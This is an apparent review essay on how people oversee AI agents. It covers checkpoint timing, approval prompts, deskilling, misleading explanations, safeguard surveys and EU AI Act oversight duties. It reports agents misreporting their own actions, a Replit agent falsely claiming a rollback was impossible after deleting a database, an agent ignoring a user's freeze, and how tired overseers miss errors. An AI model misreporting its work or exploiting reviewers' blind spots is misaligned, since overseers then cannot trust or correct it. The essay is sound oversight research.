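A likely cause is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent recorded as met. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. The explanation therefore repeated the agent's error and made it look as though someone had checked the agent's work. Bono's planted justifications similarly gave analysts a plausible reason to believe a false verdict.

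An explanation also directs attention to what the agent did. Participants readily checked its arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, but then missed a mistake elsewhere. Several wanted to know which sources the agent had not consulted. A step-by-step account of its actions doesn't include this, so people who want to know may have to do the search themselves. Many participants in the third study redid some of the work in their own browsers, which could be why the two displays produced such similar accuracy. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

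### Does overseeing AI erode the skill it needs?

Participants could repeat the agent's searches because they knew how to search the web. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge considered what happens when people no longer practise the work they are checking. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over requires unusual skill because something has already gone wrong, but manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the process behaves. She also pointed out that many operators of automated plants had first learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

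Bainbridge argued from what psychologists knew about memory and attention, and did not measure skill loss. One of the most direct measurements comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

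That is a drop of about a fifth within months. The researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for some of it. The figures also don't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention because they had come to expect the AI's help.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that an overseer of a coding agent most needs. This is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it. But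 the study covered a single session and tested whether people acquired new skills, not whether they lost existing ones.

No comparable measurement exists for people who have spent months supervising agents at work. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI", and Mitchell and colleagues cite similar reports. They also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with AI, but the study does not show that anyone had become worse at writing.

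Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to the training of AI systems. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions to model outputs, and may judge a deployed agent partly by how often users disapprove. If the explanation reads well, a tired overseer approves a poor plan that an alert one would reject. If the developer counts such approvals as successes, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users are then less likely to review carefully, so their next approvals are even less informative. This loop could arise without any developer intending it, and could also teach an agent which mistakes its users tend to overlook.

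Each step is plausible, and parts of the argument have some support. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they call the loop "potential" and give no measurements showing that training an agent on careless approvals makes it harder to oversee.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. Their main reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must keep track of as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up.

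In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. They did not check more often, but their checks were more likely to reveal the defect. People can therefore improve within a single session, although these participants had seen their results after the first three tasks, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Participants who often delegated work to agents in everyday life did no better than the rest, perhaps because nobody had ever shown them the errors they missed.

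## When in a task should a person be asked to check?

The bookkeeper reviewed her agent's work when she connected her accounts, when it asked to take an action, and when it gave her a summary. The agent could also have shown her a plan before it started, or stopped partway to show her the first few suppliers. The table compares these five moments.

| Moment | What the reviewer can know | What they can still prevent or undo | What the interruption costs |
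|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The goal and the accounts involved, but not the actions the agent will choose | Everything | Some time on settings, which may serve many later tasks |
| At the plan | The intended approach, but not whether the agent will follow it | Nearly everything, since the agent has usually only read files | One stop, while the task is still fresh in the user's mind |
| Before each action | The exact action, often without its effects or the reason for it | That action and whatever would follow from it | A stop for every action |
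| At intermediate checkpoints | The results so far, in a batch small enough to compare with the request | Later steps, and earlier ones that are reversible | A few stops, each of which requires the user to pick up the thread |
| At the end | The finished result and perhaps a record of the steps | Only reversible steps, often with much work to redo | One stop, but the longest if the user does it properly |

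As a task goes on, reviewers have more information but can prevent fewer problems. No single check would have caught all of the bookkeeper's problems. She could have blocked the agent's access to the payroll folder before the task began. A plan to "email suppliers with supporting documents" would have looked fine, so she could have caught the wrong attachment only by checking the email just before the agent sent it. The £1,840 error appeared only in the results.

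### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- **Co-planning:** working out the approach together with the agent.
- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent work and stepping in when needed.
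- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the finished work.

All the developers agreed that agents need limits, but some spent a long time on settings while others kept the defaults. The developers put considerable effort into planning. Some wrote the most important piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted, and many split a job into small tasks that they could test separately, which gave them a checkpoint at the end of each task.

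Developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finish too quickly to be worth watching. When developers did notice trouble, it was through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

They talked most about reviewing finished work, for which they had adopted shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent when they did not know the technology. Many also treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. Relying on the plan saves time, but agents do not always do what they list. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) found that the most frequent error was a mismatch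 between the action the agent listed and the one it took. One agent recorded clicking 4 July as the start date for a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a broader picture of one product, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

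Anthropic thinks this shows that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when it matters. That may be partly right, but someone who has turned off approval prompts has few ways to object other than interrupting. Users made 17 per cent of interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they can notice without following the work closely.

### Why users reject more plans than actions

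Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. This may be because people pay more attention to plans. A plan usually arrives soon after the user has set the task, and it describes the work in ordinary language. A permission request may be the fiftieth of the day, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

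Another explanation is that plans more often need changing. A request to "improve the login page" leaves many choices open, so the first plan is often a draft, and rejecting it can be a way of asking for a better one. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study expected several rounds of questions and refinements. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops were for approval or confirmation.

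These figures don't measure how well people spot danger, and neither does the overall approval rate for prompts. Anthropic tested this by planting dangerous commands in approval prompts. A similar test with faulty plans would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Plan review is worthwhile under either explanation, because users evidently make corrections when doing so takes little effort. But approving a plan cannot replace checking a particular action that the plan described only in general terms.

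### How a scheduling model places the checks

Zhou and colleagues choose checkpoints with the aim of saving time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

When something went wrong, people usually looked at the result (confirmation), searched the record from the beginning for the first error (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and then waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo).

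The model calculates how long this sequence will take on average for each possible position of the next check. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the next check comes after step *j*. The calculation has three parts:

1. The user spends time *C* confirming the result at step *j*.
2. If every step since *i* was correct, the agent continues from *j*.
3. If not, the user inspects each step from *i* + 1 until they find the first error, at step *m*. Each inspection takes time *D*, and explaining the correction takes *F*. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*, taking *R* for each, and the last step known to be correct is now *m* − 1.

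If each step has the same probability *p* of being correct, and the times don't vary, the expected time is:

T(i, j) = C + p^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The sum (Σ) covers every possible position of the first error, from *m* = *i* + 1 to *j*. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, assuming the best choice of later checks. An algorithm starts from the final step, which always has a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. The full version lets reliability and timing differ between steps, so it places more checks around steps where errors are likely.

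The model assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that users don't know the task well enough to go straight to the error, and that one error makes every later step wrong. It also assumes that when a user confirms a step, all the earlier steps are correct. This last assumption is optimistic, because people often accept wrong results. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials.

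### The comparison with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task twice, once with checks placed by the model and once with a check only at the end.

| Measure | Check only at the end | Intermediate checks |
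|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 of 48 (15%) | 39 of 48 (81%) |

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5 per cent. They cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late. People spent more total time confirming results, but each confirmation was 38 per cent quicker because there was less to look at.

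The study reported participants' opinions of intermediate checks, but not whether the finished work had fewer errors. Eighty-one per cent agreed that the checks reduced errors, and 83 per cent agreed that they helped prevent harmful ones.

The average saving in real use would probably be smaller. Every trial in the time comparison contained an error, but some real runs have none, and extra checks only add time to those. Participants also had nothing else to do while they waited. The bookkeeper would have to leave her VAT return for each check and find her place again afterwards.

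### Twenty steps with a 5 per cent error rate

Suppose an agent carries out 20 steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of error. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so about 64 per cent of runs would contain at least one error.

The next table applies Zhou and colleagues' model to this task, using times from their image-editing simulation: ten seconds to confirm a result, three to inspect a step during diagnosis, and ten to redo a step. It assumes the reviewer notices every error. The totals leave out the agent's first run and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same under each schedule.

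| Schedule | Average number of checks | Steps inspected to find errors | Steps redone | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 21.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 224 seconds |
| After every five steps | 5.05 | 2.96 | 3.16 | 91 seconds |
| Only at the end | 2.05 | 8.22 | 11.05 | 156 seconds |

The user has to correct an average of 1.05 errors under every schedule, and each correction requires an extra check. The schedules differ in how much work an error spoils. With a check after every step, the agent redoes only the faulty step, but with a single check at the end, an error in step 1 means redoing all 20 steps.

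Checking every five steps takes the least time of the three, but only if interruptions take no time beyond the check itself. If the user also needs more than about 22 seconds to get back to other work after each check, a single check at the end takes less time than checking every five steps.

Better agents also need fewer checks. With a 1 per cent error rate, checking only at the end adds 39 seconds, while checking every five steps adds 50. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step task, the best schedule at 99 per cent reliability had a single check at the end. But more reliable agents also get longer tasks, and a 200-step task with a 1 per cent error rate per step still has an 87 per cent chance of containing an error.

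### One step that nobody can undo

Now suppose that step 12 sends an email. If the user checks only at the end, there is a 46 per cent chance that the email is wrong or depends on an earlier mistake. Checking every five steps reduces this to about 10 per cent, because only steps 11 and 12 are unchecked when the agent sends the email. Checking after every step still leaves a 5 per cent chance, because the agent sends the email before the user checks step 12.

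The check therefore has to come before step 12 and show the actual recipient, text and attachments, which adds about ten seconds. A schedule based only on time cannot allow for this requirement, because it rests on the assumption that the agent can repair any error by redoing the work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

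Checks before irreversible actions need not be frequent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible. The estimate is rough, because Claude made the classifications from individual tool calls and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that answers customers' emails would take irreversible actions much more often.

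Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system in which it happens. A deleted file can be recovered if there is a backup that the agent could not also delete. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, so users need to learn what can be reversed from the system that stores the data, not from the agent. Salerno and colleagues also want permission systems to make reversibility clearer.

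*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It treats payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outgoing messages as separate cases that may need different kinds of oversight. Designers can also make more actions reversible. For example, a mail program can hold each message for ten minutes, so that a user who checks it in that time can cancel it.

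### What people miss while watching an agent

Having a person watch continuously seems to avoid the problem of choosing when to ask for a check. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with an agent that operates websites on a screen. They built 16 sites that each contained a dark pattern, a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The participants watched recordings of Operator, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and could pause the video, let it continue or skip the task.

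People avoided more of the manipulations when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues count improvements in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. Overseers often succeeded by abandoning a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation.

Operator itself also accounted for much of the success in avoiding manipulation. When the researchers tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, overseers avoided the manipulation between 25 and 82 per cent of the time. These figures each come from only about a dozen people, but they suggest that a pause at the right moment does not ensure a good decision.

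The interviews help to explain why. Tang and colleagues describe attentional tunnelling, in which people look only at what the agent has chosen and stop noticing the rest of the page. One participant said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants said they switched between the two panels and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

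Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66 per cent of cases when overseeing and 59 per cent when working alone. That difference is small, and participants were not risking their own money or data. The interviews provide better evidence of narrowed attention than the percentages do.

### Why a sudden handover fails

In a handover, control passes from the agent to a person because the agent stops or the person takes over. The person then needs situation awareness, which they may have lost while the agent was working. For example, one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

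Suppose the agent stops forty minutes into the bookkeeper's task and asks, "Use the ledger balance or the statement balance?" She has been working on the VAT return, so she doesn't know which supplier the question concerns, what the agent has already done, why the balances differ, or what will follow from her answer, such as an email to the supplier or a payment. She can spend several minutes finding out or guess with one click.

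Extra time helps only if she can find the right information. An agent may have made an important choice much earlier without mentioning it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a test of whether monitoring systems can identify such choices in a long task and point users to the evidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes replacing the log of past actions with a live, editable view of the current state. In the bookkeeper's case, that view might show the disputed balance, the missing credit note and the unsent email together.

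Tang and colleagues argue that both the user and the agent should be able to start a handover. If only the user can, tunnelled attention may keep them from doing so, while an agent that asks about everything becomes a burden. *Calm Agent* (2026) adds that people should be able to check on the task whenever they choose, in the same place where the agent's requests appear. Someone who has already checked on the task has less to catch up on when the agent needs an answer.

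An agent could also try to predict when its user would want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a browser extension, PlowPilot, that asks the user only when a model predicts that they are likely to intervene. In a preliminary study, users rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than an earlier version without this prediction. But users may not always intervene when they should. If they tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, a system that has learned from their interventions may not stop for it.

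## Why are AI systems released without attention to overseers?

For an agent to pause at the right moment, its developer must build in the pause, then test it with people to learn whether they use it well. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers neglect this work because they treat oversight as separate from product quality. But at least two large companies have done some of it, so the claim that developers neglect this work needs checking before anyone tries to explain why.

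### What developers have tested

Anthropic and Microsoft have both studied people overseeing their systems and published some unflattering results. Anthropic showed 1,053 testers planted dangerous commands and reported how few they caught. Microsoft published a randomised trial of its email agent with 167 security analysts. Magentic-UI, the web agent whose explanations often failed to reveal its errors, is a Microsoft research project.

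But much of the visible attention to overseers came after release. Claude Code had relied on approval prompts since 2025, and Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing them as the default. Replit separated test data from live data after its agent deleted a customer's database. Amazon made peer review mandatory after the Kiro outage.

Companies don't have to publish their user research, so a lack of published research is weak evidence that they neglected overseers. Anthropic has not reported how many harmless commands its testers blocked, and Amazon has not said whether the engineer in the Kiro outage saw a prompt. Wang, Li and Tian catalogued the safeguards in 21 agent products from public material such as documentation and engineering blogs, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards they don't disclose.

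The products examined vary in how much they show reviewers. Devin, a coding agent, shows its plan and later its changes to the code for review. The default prompts in Manus and in ChatGPT's Actions feature ask for approval with almost no context. Some developers have clearly thought about what a reviewer needs to see, but customers usually can't find out how often reviewers catch mistakes with a given product.

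### Speed is easier to measure than oversight

According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers mostly judge agents by their speed, accuracy and the amount of work they complete. Once an agent is in use, developers often look at how many tasks it finishes and how often users disapprove. The bookkeeper's session went well by these measures, because the agent covered all twenty-seven suppliers the same day and she approved every request.

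Testing oversight also takes more work than testing a model. A developer can rerun an automated benchmark whenever it changes a model, but a study of overseers needs participants, errors planted for them to catch, and someone who knows how to interpret the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that it is unclear how often to repeat such a study, for instance after a system update or a change of staff. Results from one workplace may not hold in another.

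A developer may also lose customers by making people think harder. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like a system less when its design reduces their overreliance on it. If that holds for agents, a company that adds a useful delay could lose users to a competitor that leaves it out.

Even metrics that concern the user can fail to measure the quality of oversight. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent, a figure that Wang, Li and Tian repeat. Sandboxing spares users many interruptions and limits the damage from a bad action, but the figure doesn't measure whether people judge the remaining prompts any better.

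This explanation is plausible, but it is based on what companies publish about their evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence from inside a company that a team considered testing overseers and chose speed instead.

### Benchmarks with an ideal user, or none

Wang, Li and Tian complain that security researchers routinely assume a "perfect user" who studies each warning and permission request and is never too tired to refuse one. This assumption can make a weak safeguard look strong. If a safeguard refers 100 dangerous actions to the user, a benchmark based on this assumption would count 100 successes, while users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop about 14 of the actions.

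A benchmark without a user can err in the other direction, because it gives an agent no credit for asking a sensible question. Wang, Li and Tian cite a study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which coding agents received tasks with important details missing. Letting the agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74 per cent compared with working alone.

The usual measures of proposed safeguards also leave out the quality of people's decisions. RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action seems risky, stopped every targeted attack in controlled experiments and made the agent only 2 per cent less useful. AutoPermissions, which predicts whether a user would approve a request, matched the user's answer 85.1 per cent of the time. A system could score well on that measure by reproducing careless approvals.

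*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) recommends optimising the decisions people make with an algorithm rather than the algorithm's own performance. It cites several studies in which a more accurate algorithm did not always produce the best outcomes.

### Responsibility without control

Chatbot companies warn users that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information. Mitchell and colleagues found similar advice in industry guidelines and policy recommendations, which tell users to "audit", "review" or "double-check". They argue that products offer almost none of the tools people need to do this well. Their claim is too strong for products that show plans and changes, but a warning still takes the developer very little effort, while following it could have meant reconciling all twenty-seven suppliers again by hand.

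Users have to keep some responsibility, because they know things the developer cannot. Only someone at the bookkeeper's firm could know for certain which files a timber merchant should receive. This becomes a problem when people are responsible for more than they can see or control. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, although by its own account the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

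Green describes an older example from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen the system and kept it in use.

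Green argues that human oversight lets institutions praise an algorithm when it works and blame its operator when it doesn't. Austria's public employment service, for instance, promoted its job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

These cases show who was blamed afterwards, but they aren't evidence that companies add warnings or approval prompts to avoid blame. A warning that an AI system makes mistakes is also true, and users would be worse off without it.

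### What researchers study and what products use

Wang, Li and Tian offer a fourth explanation, that security researchers have neglected the safeguards people actually use. They collected 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins (add-on tools for agents) up to April 2026. Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a scheme. One then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the work.

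They sorted the safeguards into five categories. The table shows how many papers, products and plugins had at least one safeguard of each kind.

| Safeguard | What a person does | Papers | Products (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Chooses which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or rejects actions while the agent works | 5 | 15 | 4 |
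| Written policies | Writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labels | Marks data, tools or other agents as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent checking | States the task, which software then compares with the agent's actions | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show the clearest evidence of neglect. Most products use scope settings and runtime approval, but only four papers propose scope settings and only five propose runtime approval. Trust labels appear in eight papers but no products.

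Wang, Li and Tian found written policies in 13 papers, more than any other category, which contradicts their claim that researchers study trust labels and intent checking most. Intent checking appears in five papers, the same number as runtime approval. Two-thirds of products reportedly use written policies.

The product count for written policies also looks too high. The detailed list behind it has 14 entries, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so it covers only 11 different products. That would reduce the adoption rate from 67 to 52 per cent.

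For written policies, the mismatch is more about who is supposed to write them. None of the 13 papers calls for ordinary users to write free-form rules, according to Wang, Li and Tian, whereas four of the 14 product entries rely on users to set the rules. Researchers mostly assume that a developer, administrator or security specialist will write the rules in a formal language or a configuration file. Michael and Roesner, who looked specifically for permission systems aimed at individuals, did find six proposals that accept ordinary language.

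Users' rules can also be the weakest. In Claude Code and Cursor, people can write instructions in a file that the agent reads, but the instructions work only if the model obeys them, as Lemkin discovered with his freeze. Wang, Li and Tian conclude that end users get the least reliable enforcement by default. However, the software itself enforces some of the controls they list, including Claude Code's blocked commands and the permission options in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool.

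The survey's choice of sources may explain part of the apparent neglect. Its search covered leading conferences in security, computer systems, machine learning, software engineering and language processing, as well as an online preprint archive. It did not include the main human-computer interaction conferences, where one would expect much of the research on overseers to appear. Several relevant studies, including Salerno and colleagues' interviews with practitioners, are also more recent than the survey.

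The lack of products also doesn't prove that researchers chose the wrong subject. Companies may be waiting for trust labels that work more often. Wang, Li and Tian instead suggest that the labels failed to catch on because people don't naturally think of data sources as trusted or untrusted, and they point out that even the versions requiring little effort have no users. But those versions were less than two years old when the survey ended, and one of them, CaMeL, could guarantee security on only 77 per cent of the tasks in its evaluation.

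### Does wide adoption show that people are more reliable?

Wang, Li and Tian describe the products as a "natural experiment". All 21 rely on people in some way and none uses intent checking, from which they infer that human involvement is more reliable than automation alone. They give four other reasons for the same conclusion:

- A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague for a model to judge every action against it.
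- Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a more capable model could not supply it.
- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a second model that checks it.
- A direct rule, such as "read only the files in this project", leaves software nothing to infer.

The first two reasons show that people have information the agent needs, but not that an approval prompt is a good way to get it. A question before the task starts might work better. The last reason supports having software enforce clear rules exactly, rather than having people approve each action.

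The adoption figures add little to these arguments. They don't amount to a natural experiment, because every product kept people involved and nobody compared how much harm followed. Companies could have chosen approval prompts because the prompts were familiar, quick to build, popular with corporate customers or useful for assigning responsibility. They may also have copied one another.

Scope settings, the most widely adopted category, are an awkward example of human reliability. They include sandboxes, which Wang, Li and Tian count as human involvement because a person configures them, but a sandbox works without anyone's attention once configured. Wang, Li and Tian also describe current human participation as "broken", so they can hardly treat adoption as proof that a safeguard works.

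Since April, Anthropic has made automated review the default in Claude Code, one of the 21 products. Adoption is not good evidence of reliability, so this change does little to undermine Wang, Li and Tian's conclusion. A better test of both approaches is how many dangerous actions they stop and how much useful work they prevent.

Some developers may regard poor oversight as a temporary problem that better models will solve. Wang, Li and Tian argue that no model can know a preference the user has never expressed. Mitchell and colleagues add that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on users' approval does not solve the problem if users approve carelessly. Neither group shows how much human involvement a much more reliable agent would need, but people are already using current agents.

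### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, including certain uses in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market. An agent that reconciles supplier accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

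These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page in its online edition of the Act, sets out what providers must do. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

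- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output; and
- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks. The AI Act does not specify how many cases one overseer may handle or how long they should have for each.

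Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although much of the bias depends on the deployer's workplace. A provider can design a clear warning, but the hospital or employer decides whether its staff have time to read it. Article 26 covers part of this gap by requiring training and support.

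Awareness may also not be enough. In Li and colleagues' experiment, few people who had received a general warning noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because a court would have to establish that someone had relied too much on the system, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

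### Does the law ask for evidence that oversight works?

The Act requires testing but does not explicitly require a test with real overseers. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. The tests must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in that part of the Act, including effective human oversight. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to include signed test reports and an assessment of the oversight measures needed.

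Together, these provisions support asking providers for some evidence that overseers can do their job, since a system must allow effective oversight and testing must ensure compliance. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors for overseers to catch, and it makes testing in real-world conditions optional. A provider could argue that a working stop button, clear instructions and a training course are enough.

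Langer and colleagues expect compliance tests to fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might ask whether overseers have learned about automation bias, whether they have been adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. An organisation could answer yes to every question while its staff missed most of the system's errors. An experiment would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they noticed and corrected bad outputs. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

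European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that following a technical standard creates only a presumption of compliance. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether oversight was effective in that case. The paper also criticises Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as proper understanding, and for naming automation bias but omitting problems such as exhaustion and poor motivation.

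In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and its 2024 profile for generative AI lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, included "human-agent trust exploitation" in its top ten for agents. In this type of exploitation, an attacker or a faulty agent takes advantage of a person's trust to get a harmful action approved. Neither organisation's advice creates a legal duty to test overseers.

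### Can oversight rules make a bad system easier to adopt?

Green argues that a rule requiring oversight can do harm if nobody checks that the oversight works. He examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of risk assessment used in the United States, one in criminal justice and one in child welfare.

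Some of the policies restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. An agency can get around this by having an official approve each result without examining it. Other policies require that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, but discretion does not always improve the result. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

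The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which people understand the algorithm, can override it and consider other information. Green found that none of these policies defined "meaningful". He also cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, much as the green ticks did in the study of Magentic-UI.

Green's second criticism is that oversight makes a doubtful system seem safe enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that must never change a sentence, and that the concerns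 about its accuracy remain if it can.

Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is stronger than his evidence that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. He supports the first claim with many experiments and field studies, though he also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence for the second claim consists of individual cases, so it does not show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they could not have promised human review. Most of his examples also involve a single score or match, whereas an agent's user may have to follow dozens of actions.

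Sterz and colleagues respond that it is too early to dismiss oversight, because neither critics nor supporters have had a clear account of when it is effective. They propose that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. They also point to designs that have worked. In one, a system proposes a short list of answers that very likely includes the right one. A person chooses from the list unless it has only one answer, in which case the system decides alone. On some tasks, people decided more accurately when limited to the list.

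These conditions are also a reason not to blame users automatically. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer must be morally responsible for the outcome and have the right intentions, and that responsibility depends on power, knowledge and self-control. The bookkeeper had the power to block the email but did not know what was in the attachment. A developer that kept this information out of the prompt could not fairly place all the moral responsibility on her, regardless of its terms of service.

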